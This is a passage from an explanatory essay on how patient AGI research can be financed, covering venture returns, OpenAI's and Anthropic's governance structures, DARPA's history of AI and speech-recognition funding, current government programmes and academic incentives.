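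A venture fund that gets its money back from failed companies still needs very large gains from its winners. If the eleven failures in the twenty-company example had each repaid their $5 million, the two winners would have had to grow 21-fold instead of 26-fold. Investors get this money back only if a buyer makes a deal with the company. When researchers leave individually, the new employer pays them and owes the investors nothing. Thinking Machines, for example, lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026.

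*The AI Neolab Wild West*, a case for neolabs by the venture firm NEA, is more optimistic about acquisitions. It argues that large companies will pay high prices for AI they can't build quickly enough themselves, but that they want a specific capability rather than general intelligence. A lab that hopes to sell itself therefore has a reason to become good at one thing, even if it raised its money to pursue AGI. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital, however, told the Journal that "if you're incrementally better than alternatives, you don't matter", and that the vast majority of neolabs would produce something only slightly better.

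Leonis predicts that venture funds, large companies and government funds will gradually move to the labs that suit them, and doesn't expect the whole boom to collapse. This has partly happened already. Nvidia is SSI's largest known backer, and the British state owns part of Ineffable. Neither needs to sell its stake within ten years, so labs with distant goals may come to depend on investors like these, and on venture funds mainly to pay for the first few years.

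Founders can also block an exit. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, according to press reports, and Sutskever refused. Meta then hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross. A sale would have given SSI's investors a return a year after the lab began, but would have put its research under Mark Zuckerberg's control.

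## Nonprofits, public benefit companies and founder control

A founder can turn down a buyer, as Sutskever did, only while the company's other owners can't force a sale. Founders usually lose that protection as they raise money. One who sells a fifth of the company in each round has 41% of the shares left after four rounds. Later investors often negotiate board seats and vetoes as well, and sometimes the right to make every shareholder sell when they do. Most of these investors run funds that last about ten years, so a founder who expects AGI to take twenty years will probably disagree with them about when to sell.

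The law can also favour the investors. The founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, ran it largely as a public service and adopted rules to limit the influence of eBay, which owned 28% of the shares. In 2010 a judge in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, struck down one of those rules. He held that directors of an ordinary company can't defend a policy whose admitted purpose isn't to benefit its shareholders. AI founders who wanted to put research ahead of returns therefore needed a different legal form or a way to keep voting control.

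### OpenAI as a nonprofit

A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money but has to spend it on its stated purpose, so no investor can demand a return from it or sell it. OpenAI's founders, who included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, chose this form in December 2015. In their announcement, they described the research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

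Donors can wait indefinitely, but they can also stop giving. OpenAI eventually received about $130 million in donations, far less than donors had pledged. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. In 2017 OpenAI spent roughly $8 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind lost £302 million, which Google covered.

OpenAI's founders decided in 2017 that donations would never be enough. OpenAI later published some of their emails and said they had expected to need billions of dollars a year, mainly for compute. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports trial evidence that they considered many ways of raising the money, including a cryptocurrency. They favoured adding a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it. OpenAI says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of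 the board and the chief executive's job. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his family office had registered a company for the purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that they should either leave or carry on as a nonprofit, and he stopped his regular donations. He left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

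Musk had no deadline for getting his money back, so he was more patient than a venture fund, but he still wanted control in exchange. That same year, DeepMind's founders were trying to get out of a similar arrangement with Google.

### Capped returns and Microsoft

In March 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled. The subsidiary's first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. The cap was supposed to keep enormous profits from AGI out of private hands, while the nonprofit's board decided what the company did and when.

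A fixed cap on returns also limits how long an investor should be willing to wait. Suppose the cap is $100 per dollar invested and the investor gives the company a one-in-ten chance of success. At a discount rate of 10%, the payout needed to break even exceeds the cap after 24 years, so the investor should refuse if the wait is longer. At 30%, it exceeds the cap in less than nine years. The Economist later reported that OpenAI had agreed to raise its caps by 20% a year from 2025, which removes the problem for investors who require an annual return of 20% or less.

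Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and $13 billion in total by 2023. In return it got a capped share of the profits and the right to use OpenAI's technology, except for anything that the nonprofit's board declared to be AGI. Microsoft could therefore lose access to the most valuable result. But according to leaked documents discussed in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), the two companies also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its technology could generate $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan think such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what the systems can do. The definition also made the most important protection in the contract depend on a judgement about earnings instead of one about the technology.

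A cap on investors' returns is only a contract, so the company and its investors can rewrite it. They have the most reason to do so when the company needs more money.

### The board's power in practice

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, the largest of them, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

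Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to resign, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also had a financial interest in the company, as they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued it at around $86 billion. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left the board. Investors had no vote under nonprofit control, but the board couldn't prevent the staff from leaving.

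### The 2025 recapitalisation

The next investors wanted the caps removed. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. In 2025 a group led by the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but could cut the sum to $20 billion if the change didn't happen by the end of the year.

OpenAI first proposed that the nonprofit give up control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had the power to challenge this. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It completed the restructuring that October. The for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of them, Microsoft about 27%, and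 employees and other investors the rest. The foundation can still appoint and remove the directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission on questions of safety and security.

The foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, a thousand times what donors had given. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified in 2026 that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, and CBS News put the value the company had created for the nonprofit at around $200 billion. What the nonprofit gave up is harder to measure. Under the caps, it would have received nearly all of the profits if they had been enormous. It now gets about a quarter, plus a right to more shares if their value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The foundation may have sold its claim cheaply if AGI turns out to be worth as much as the founders expected in 2019, but it got a very good price if OpenAI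 would otherwise have run out of money.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a charity and of enriching themselves. He asked the court to send more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had come with no such promise and that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself.

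On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. California allows three years for claims about a charity's purpose and two for claims of unjust enrichment. The jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge thought that would be difficult because when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans is a question of fact.

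The verdict is discouraging for donors who want to fund patient research, because a donor who objects to a later change has to notice it and sue within a few years. The two attorneys general had more influence over OpenAI's structure than the person who had given $38 million to start it.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Delaware has allowed them since 2013. This form addresses the Craigslist ruling, because directors can turn down a takeover bid or a profitable product to serve the public purpose, and shareholders will find it hard to sue them for it.

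Public benefit status lets directors be patient but doesn't require it, since they decide how much weight each interest gets. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company. Since 2020 a simple majority of the votes has been enough to turn a Delaware public benefit corporation back into an ordinary company, so its status depends on whoever controls the votes. Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its public benefit status in Nevada in May 2024, but the press didn't report it until more than a year later.

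### Anthropic's trust and founder share

Seven people who left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money."

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, gave a special class of shares, Class T, to trustees with no financial stake in the company. These shares earn no money but let the trustees elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and three of the five later, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees now elect four of seven, so investors can't replace a majority of the board with people who want a quick sale, however many shares they buy.

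The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors they choose. The trust's original rules also let a large enough majority of shareholders amend it without the trustees' consent. One of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's main findings from the October 2026 filing is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He also considers the trustees well qualified to govern a company but less qualified to judge AI safety.

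Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) introduced a protection for the founders. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on all shareholder decisions, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each, and Anthropic tells buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Companies such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have almost no votes, although each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

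Without the Class F share, the founders would have little voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of them. After those gifts, the Class F share would give the founders a majority of the votes with about 2% of the shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes limits on this control. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the split among public shareholders. It disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

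Once Anthropic's Class F share is gone, its directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third facing election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Most large American companies have switched this century to electing every director annually, because that makes boards more responsive to shareholders. The trust would still choose most of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic warns in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. An ordinary patient company gives up money now to earn more later, but by including the long term, Anthropic is reserving the right to give up money altogether. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new models were safe,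 and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise is easier to believe because shareholders can't remove him for keeping it, though they also can't remove him if he breaks it.

### Whether extra votes make companies more patient

Dual-class shares, which give insiders more votes than their money would buy, are now common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found them in 41% of American stock-market listings in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

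In theory, these structures should help. In Stein's model, managers cut fewer good long-term projects if they give less weight to today's share price. With the same illustrative values as before, if secure control cuts that weight from 0.05 to 0.01, the required return falls from 27% to 13%. It stays above 10% because even a founder who can't be outvoted may need to issue shares or pay staff with them.

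Ritter also compared the returns of technology companies that had listed since 1980 with those of similar stocks. Three years after listing, the dual-class companies were about 19 percentage points ahead, and those with one class of shares were 2.4 points behind. That suggests investors had underestimated the dual-class companies, but three years is too short to show much about patience. Jordan, Kim and Liu (2016) give more direct evidence. They found that dual-class companies faced less short-term pressure from the market than similar single-class ones and spent more on research relative to their size. But founders who already plan long projects are probably more likely to insist on extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the extra research.

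Other evidence is less favourable. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied about 500 American dual-class companies. The more the insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity, the more the chief executive earned and the worse the company's acquisitions were for other shareholders. At Anthropic this gap is already very wide, and it will grow as the founders give their shares away. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that dual-class companies tend to be worth more than similar companies when they list, but the advantage fades over roughly six to nine years. This supports the common proposal that extra votes should expire on a fixed date. Anthropic's extra votes depend on how long the founders stay, which could be decades.

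The Danish charitable foundations that control large companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk are a closer parallel to OpenAI's foundation. Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less than others, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Most of these companies sell established products, however, and none has had to raise tens of billions of dollars to stay in business.

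### The objection about accountability

The main objection to founder control is that shareholders can't vote out reckless or mistaken managers. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary on the filing, complains that investors must have faith that seven founders will always do the right thing. The Straits Times cites Meta as a warning. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety.

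Anthropic's founders split their votes among seven people, and an independent trust picks most of the board, so nobody there has as much power as Zuckerberg has at Meta. But stock-exchange rules that normally require independent members on the committee that nominates directors exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic is using that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The objection is strongest if founders have misjudged the science. A patient founder can follow a bad research plan for much longer than an impatient one, and outsiders can't tell a bad plan from a good one until late.

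### Control and the need for capital

Refusing investors the terms they want limits how much they will invest, and training frontier models takes more money than donors give. OpenAI removed its ban on investors in 2019 and its caps on their returns in 2025. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion in one round, more than 900 times its total donations. It kept the foundation's right to choose the board, which doesn't affect investors as long as everyone agrees.

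Anthropic has refused its investors votes and still raised about $107 billion around its listing. Investors accept such terms from a company whose revenue grew by 47% in a quarter. OpenAI has recently had more trouble raising money. It has postponed a possible listing from late 2026 to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It also cut its target for a private round before the listing from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of cash use, $20 billion would last a little over five months.

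Voting control also doesn't reduce a company's bills. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. It owes $69.8 billion of that within a year, about what it would earn in a year at the September quarter's rate. Its cash at the end of September and the money it raised in November together cover little more than a quarter of the total. Competition adds to the pressure, because Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as expecting to lose to its rivals unless its models can take over the work of improving AI.

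The founders have the votes to hold back a profitable model for a year, but the company would still have to pay its suppliers. If money ran short, new investors could demand votes before investing, much as OpenAI's investors demanded an end to the caps on their returns.

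## Government funders

A government can pay for research without ever selling the result, because it has no investors waiting for an exit and can count benefits that go to other people. Speech recognition took about 26 years to get from an American defence programme to a mass-market product. If a project were certain to succeed but took that long, each dollar spent would have to return about $2.40 at Britain's official discount rate of 3.5%, $12 for a company using 10%, and more than $900 for a venture fund using 30%.

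Legislators vote on government money every year, and officials have to tell them what it is for. American defence agencies paid for most of the country's early AI research, and they usually lost patience when they could no longer explain how the work would help the military.

### The 1960s: a few centres and few conditions

The Air Force paid for almost all of the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. AI research stayed small until 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, opened an office for computing. The office's first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, told his superiors that AI would lead to better systems for commanding troops. That purpose was broad enough to cover research on theorem proving, language, vision and robots.

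The office concentrated its money on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon University), Stanford and, a little later, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). One MIT computing project spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. According to National Academies Press, the leading researchers could work with essentially no concern for immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years. That is at least as long as a venture fund lasts, and the office did not expect its money back.

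### The Mansfield Amendment

DARPA began asking more of the research it funded before Congress did. Its director later testified that he had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 to steer the agency towards military uses. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts, the new head of the computing office, gave AI its own line in the budget, so he had to defend its funding separately.

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Some of the military's support for basic research then declined swiftly, according to National Academies Press.

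The figures from the time are less dramatic. Senator Mike Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check how the department had applied his rule. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* found that the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. The disqualified projects still using that year's money accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2% of the research budget. The Navy dropped a study of tooth decay it had funded for 14 years, because most sailors don't stay long enough to benefit. The Air Force dropped a study of migrating swans, which can collide with aircraft. According to an Air Force account printed in Physics Today in 1970, the service had mainly used the rule to decide where to cut, because its budget was falling by much more than the value of the doubtful projects.

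DARPA disqualified none of its projects. GAO thought it had been lenient, and questioned a $9.6 million plan to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, which seemed better suited to the civilian National Science Foundation. But DARPA now had to write down the military relevance of every project. A year later Congress softened the wording to require only a potential relationship to a military function, but the practice of asking about military relevance continued. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford still received nearly as much AI money as before, with more requests for interim reports and tangible results. The audit covered only projects that were already running, so it couldn't count the ones that researchers no longer proposed.

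### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more requests for AI money, and Edinburgh's researchers wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists.

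Lighthill approved of AI that automated a particular job and of computer models that helped explain the brain. He saw little reason to fund the work in between, which he called "Building Robots" and which included general problem-solving programs. Such programs failed, he argued, because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively as they were given more knowledge. The successful programs contained a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. He considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". Respected scientists had written to him predicting machines with intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s, and he recommended comparing such forecasts with the field's earlier ones.

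Lighthill's argument was mainly about difficulty. He didn't complain that general AI would pay off too late for a government, and he was content to fund brain research for the sake of knowledge. But he wanted each kind of research to have a clear aim, and the only one he could find for general AI was its usefulness to the other two kinds. An overview published with the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost ten years among the British academic establishment, including the council itself.

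The report also worried the Pentagon, which set up a panel to review DARPA's own AI research. Several leading AI researchers on the panel raised some of the same questions. DARPA moved money from robotics to work tied to a military mission. SRI suffered most because it had committed itself to a mobile robot called Shakey. Some of the planning and vision methods developed for Shakey have lasted.

### Speech recognition, 1971 to 1997

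In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that understood 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people. DARPA paid $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts planned to continue it for another five.

*DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), a history written with the agency's support, reports that the best system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, exceeded the programme's targets. But Harpy had been trained and tested on the same five speakers, who used a narrow range of sentences. The test procedure had not been fully agreed in advance, and some of DARPA's own managers thought the programme had failed. DARPA ended the programme without funding the second five years.

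Two doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, had written one of the programme's systems, called Dragon. They relied on statistics, mainly how likely one word was to come after another, while most of their colleagues thought a computer needed grammar and an understanding of the subject to follow speech. The Bakers moved to IBM in 1975, where their program took about an hour to decode one sentence. According to MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* (1998), they wanted to offer customers something simpler, but IBM thought it was too early. In 1979 they left for Verbex, a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, but Exxon gave up speech recognition less than three years later.

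The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982 with no venture capital and savings that they expected to last 18 months. They funded the company with custom projects, early products and, from 1986, DARPA contracts. In 1990 they released a dictation program, but users had to pause after every word. Late in 1993 the Bakers calculated that ordinary desktop computers would be fast enough for natural speech within a few years, and they sold a quarter of the company to the disk-drive maker Seagate to pay for the work. Dragon NaturallySpeaking went on sale in June 1997. IBM released a competing product that August, and together the two companies sold about 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

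Dragon's yearly revenue had reached $68 million by the time the Bakers sold it in 2000, according to the Saras Institute's *History of Speech and Language Technology*. The Belgian buyer, Lernout & Hauspie, paid in its own shares and collapsed in an accounting scandal within months, so the Bakers got almost nothing for those shares.

DARPA paid for the research that led to Dragon, but it stopped funding speech recognition on a large scale for about eight years, until 1984. The case is therefore only partly the success for patient public money that it is usually described as. IBM continued throughout, and the technology survived because the impatient funders didn't all leave at the same time. Some of the delay had nothing to do with funding, because no amount of money in 1980 would have put a fast enough computer on an office desk.

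When DARPA resumed funding speech recognition, it agreed the tests with researchers beforehand. Every year the teams ran their systems on the same recordings, and by the autumn of 1989 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. The scores gave officials a sign of progress to show their superiors years before there was a product, much as surrogate endpoints let companies run shorter cancer trials. Successful methods also spread quickly, because every team could see which ones scored well. According to National Academies Press, the tests may also have narrowed the range of approaches that researchers tried.

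### Strategic Computing

Funding for speech research resumed as part of a much larger programme. Roland and Shiman (2002) describe in *Strategic Computing* how DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 trying to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to improve chips, computers and AI software together, so that progress in each would help the others.

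DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to get the money from Congress. According to Roland and Shiman, quoted in the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he reasoned that a "technology base" meant little to anybody outside computing. So DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Cooper also appealed to the Reagan administration's arms build-up and to fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project. About 60% of the money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors.

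The programme changed the balance of federal spending on AI, as figures in National Academies Press show.

| Federal AI funding | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44 million | $86 million |
| Applied research, without Strategic Computing | $12.5 million | $73 million |
| Applied research, with Strategic Computing | $61.5 million | $188 million |
| Applied share, without Strategic Computing | 22% | 46% |
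| Applied share, with Strategic Computing | 58% | 69% |

Funding for basic research almost doubled, but applied research grew even faster, so the applied share rose. The shares are rough because DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research, even though its goals required fundamental advances. In these years civilian agencies raised their spending on basic research from $12 million to $35 million, and the Defense Department's share of basic research funding fell from 73% to 59%.

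The promised applications gave Congress a reason to fund the programme, but contractors struggled to meet the deadlines for them. Computers became much faster, while AI software lagged behind. The programme relied on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. It aimed to build a general system that could be adapted to any subject, but engineers had to design each expert system separately. New companies selling expert systems and the special computers that ran them found fewer customers than they expected, and the market for the computers collapsed. By 1991 the programme's managers had replaced the goal of machine intelligence with one they could measure, a computer that performed a trillion operations a second.

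Politics could also end a manager's plans without a technical failure. In 1990 the Bush administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, after he invested in an American technology company that was talking to Japanese investors, because the White House objected to government agencies choosing which businesses to back. DARPA had paid Roland and Shiman to write their history, and a later head of its computing research wanted to cancel the contract. He feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies.

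### Neural networks

Public funding for the research behind today's models was similarly irregular. DARPA began a two-year exploratory programme on neural networks in 1988 and later extended its support to eight years. Funding then declined, and by the late 1990s most machine learning researchers preferred statistical methods with a firmer mathematical basis. DARPA returned to the field in 2009 with a programme on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Three years later, a deep network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin and companies began to invest heavily.

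Alspector and Dietterich present this as evidence of DARPA's foresight, and the timing supports them. But the winning network came from the University of Toronto, where the group had long relied on Canadian public funds. Several governments were paying small sums for an unfashionable idea, and each could continue whether or not the others were right.

DARPA got a quicker return from a programme it began in 2003 to build a computer assistant for office workers. Some of the programme's researchers later founded Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. In 2018 DARPA announced it would spend $2 billion on AI over about five years, including work on common sense and on systems that continue to learn after training.

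### What governments pay for now

Most of the money governments have announced since 2025 is for using AI or building the computers that run it. The totals are hard to compare because some include private money or funds that were already in the budget.

The US government still pays for university research, mainly through the National Science Foundation. In July 2025 the foundation and its partners announced $100 million for a group of AI research institutes. Each institute normally receives about $20 million over five years and works on an assigned theme, such as new materials. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each for help in using AI models, with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to apply AI to scientific problems, with the goal of a first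 working demonstration on at least one of them within 270 days.

Britain has gone furthest in legislating for patient research funding. Parliament set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 and allowed it to favour projects with a high risk of failure. Ministers can't dissolve it for ten years. The Treasury still decides its budget, and in June 2025 promised it at least £1 billion over four years for all fields of science. One of its AI programmes has £59 million to find ways to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely. The government is also spending up to £750 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh and up to £500 million on a unit that invests in British AI companies such as Ineffable Intelligence.

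The European Union's most open-ended money comes from the European Research Council, which gives individual scientists up to about €2.5 million over five years for projects of their own choosing. AI researchers compete for these grants with researchers in all other fields. The larger sums are for infrastructure. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund of public and private money for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. That October it set aside about €1 billion to encourage industry and public services to use AI.

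China has named general AI as a research goal more openly than most governments. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists about 30 organisations working on it, including the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Some train large models, as American labs do, while others try to imitate the brain or connect it to computers. The state is involved almost everywhere, according to Hannas and colleagues, though companies such as Baidu and Alibaba run some of the largest projects. China's recent plans emphasise putting AI to use. In August 2025 the government set a target of 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027.

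China's national venture capital fund, which began work in December 2025, is meant to last 20 years, twice as long as an ordinary venture fund. It is also meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion), much of it from local governments and private investors. The fund covers many technologies besides AI, and it is still expected to exit its investments eventually.

### Whether only states could pay for AGI

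The Prague investors wanted governments to pay for AGI at first and expected private money to follow once somebody had a promising approach. Marian Gazdik told Futurism that "investors are like sheep" because they always wait for somebody else to make the first big move. No government had made AGI a priority at the time.

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) compared AGI with the atomic bomb. Extra money would have achieved little in 1932, because physicists didn't yet know which problems to solve, but by 1942 they could divide the work among thousands of engineers. If AI reached that stage, a state might spend the same share of its economic output as the United States did at the peak of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. That share was about 0.4%, or $80 billion a year for the United States, which Levin and Maas thought private companies effectively couldn't afford.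 In their view, DARPA had already made one such attempt with Strategic Computing, but had started too early.

Private companies have since passed that figure. Alphabet alone planned to spend more than twice as much on data centres and equipment in 2026, although some of that serves ordinary cloud customers. Levin and Maas allowed for this, arguing that the big technology companies would invest far more if a lab could show AGI was within reach. They didn't foresee that customers would start paying for an incomplete system, which let companies raise the money without first agreeing on how to finish it.

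The Prague investors were partly right about the earlier period. Public money supported speech recognition and neural networks when few companies would, and private investors followed once the methods worked. But governments rarely paid for general AI under that name. DARPA came closest in the 1980s, when it chose expert systems, which turned out to be the wrong approach. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 without waiting for a government to invest first. Nobody can say how much later today's models would have arrived without the public research, since Bell Labs and IBM were also working on parts of the problem.

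Governments would now find it hard to take over the funding. ARIA's promised budget, which covers all fields of science, is about £250 million a year. According to Forlini, OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, or about as much as ARIA's annual budget every three days.

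## Universities

Governments pay for much of their AI research through universities. Most academic projects on today's large models take less than a year, although universities seem well suited to slow work because they have no shareholders and their professors don't have to find customers. The projects are short because researchers need grants, publications and permanent jobs by particular dates.

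### Grants, papers, tenure and theses

An American professor usually pays students and buys equipment with grants that last three to five years. A project that takes twenty years therefore needs about five grants in a row. Even if the professor had an 80% chance of winning each one, the chance of winning all five would be only about one in three.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computing research, approved 19% of applications in its 2025 financial year, down from 26%, according to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*. It spent about as much as before but made about 20% fewer new grants. A professor now has to write more than five applications on average to win one grant, up from about four. Allen and Taufer, both professors, warn that when promotion depends on grants, researchers may study what they can get money for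 instead of what they consider most important. They raise this as a concern for others to investigate and do not measure how often it happens.

Other scientists in the field review the applications, and they tend to give unusual ideas lower scores. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested this at an American university by randomly assigning reviewers to medical research proposals, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Their results, published in 2016, showed that highly novel proposals got lower scores. When four in five applications fail, a slightly lower score can be enough to get a proposal rejected.

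AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines several times a year. In *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a report on an NSF workshop, Gil and Jha (2024) describe groups that run experiments continuously to keep up. Some groups that share computers give priority to whoever has the next deadline. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 lead authors of papers on foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Their projects took about five months on average, and half took four months or less.

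A new professor in the United States usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. The committee that decides looks at papers, grants and the opinions of outside experts, which puts original work at a disadvantage. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) studied papers published in 2001 and found that the most novel were more likely than others to end up among the top 1% by citations. But they were less likely to be there in the first few years, which might be the only years a tenure committee sees.

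Tenured professors can wait years for results, but their doctoral students have around five years to finish a thesis and need papers before then to get a job. Students do a large part of academic AI research, and according to Gil and Jha they mostly work on well-defined pieces that they can publish separately. A professor who wants to spend ten years on an idea that may not work has to divide it into such pieces or do without students.

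### Why tolerating failure encourages exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how the terms of a job affect the choice between a familiar method and an untried one. In the simplest version, a researcher works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. The familiar method succeeds with probability k. The new method's chance of success is unknown. The researcher initially estimates it at n, which is lower than k, but one success would raise the estimate to q, which is higher than k.

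A researcher who stays with the known method can expect 2k successes. Someone who tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the known one can expect n + nq + (1 − n)k. Trying the new method is therefore better when

n ≥ k / (1 + q − k)

Suppose the known method works half the time and one success would raise the new method's estimated chance of success to 75%. With two periods ahead, the new method is worth trying if its initial chance is at least 40%. The researcher accepts worse odds now to gain information that will be useful later. With five periods ahead, 25% is enough, because there is more time to use a discovery.

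The funder's terms can change that choice. If the funder drops anybody who fails in the first period, the new method is worth trying only if its initial chance of success is at least 43%. A researcher who puts the chance at 42% would try it with secure funding but not without. If the funder pays only for success in the second period, the new method is worth trying at any initial chance above zero, because an early failure doesn't reduce the researcher's pay.

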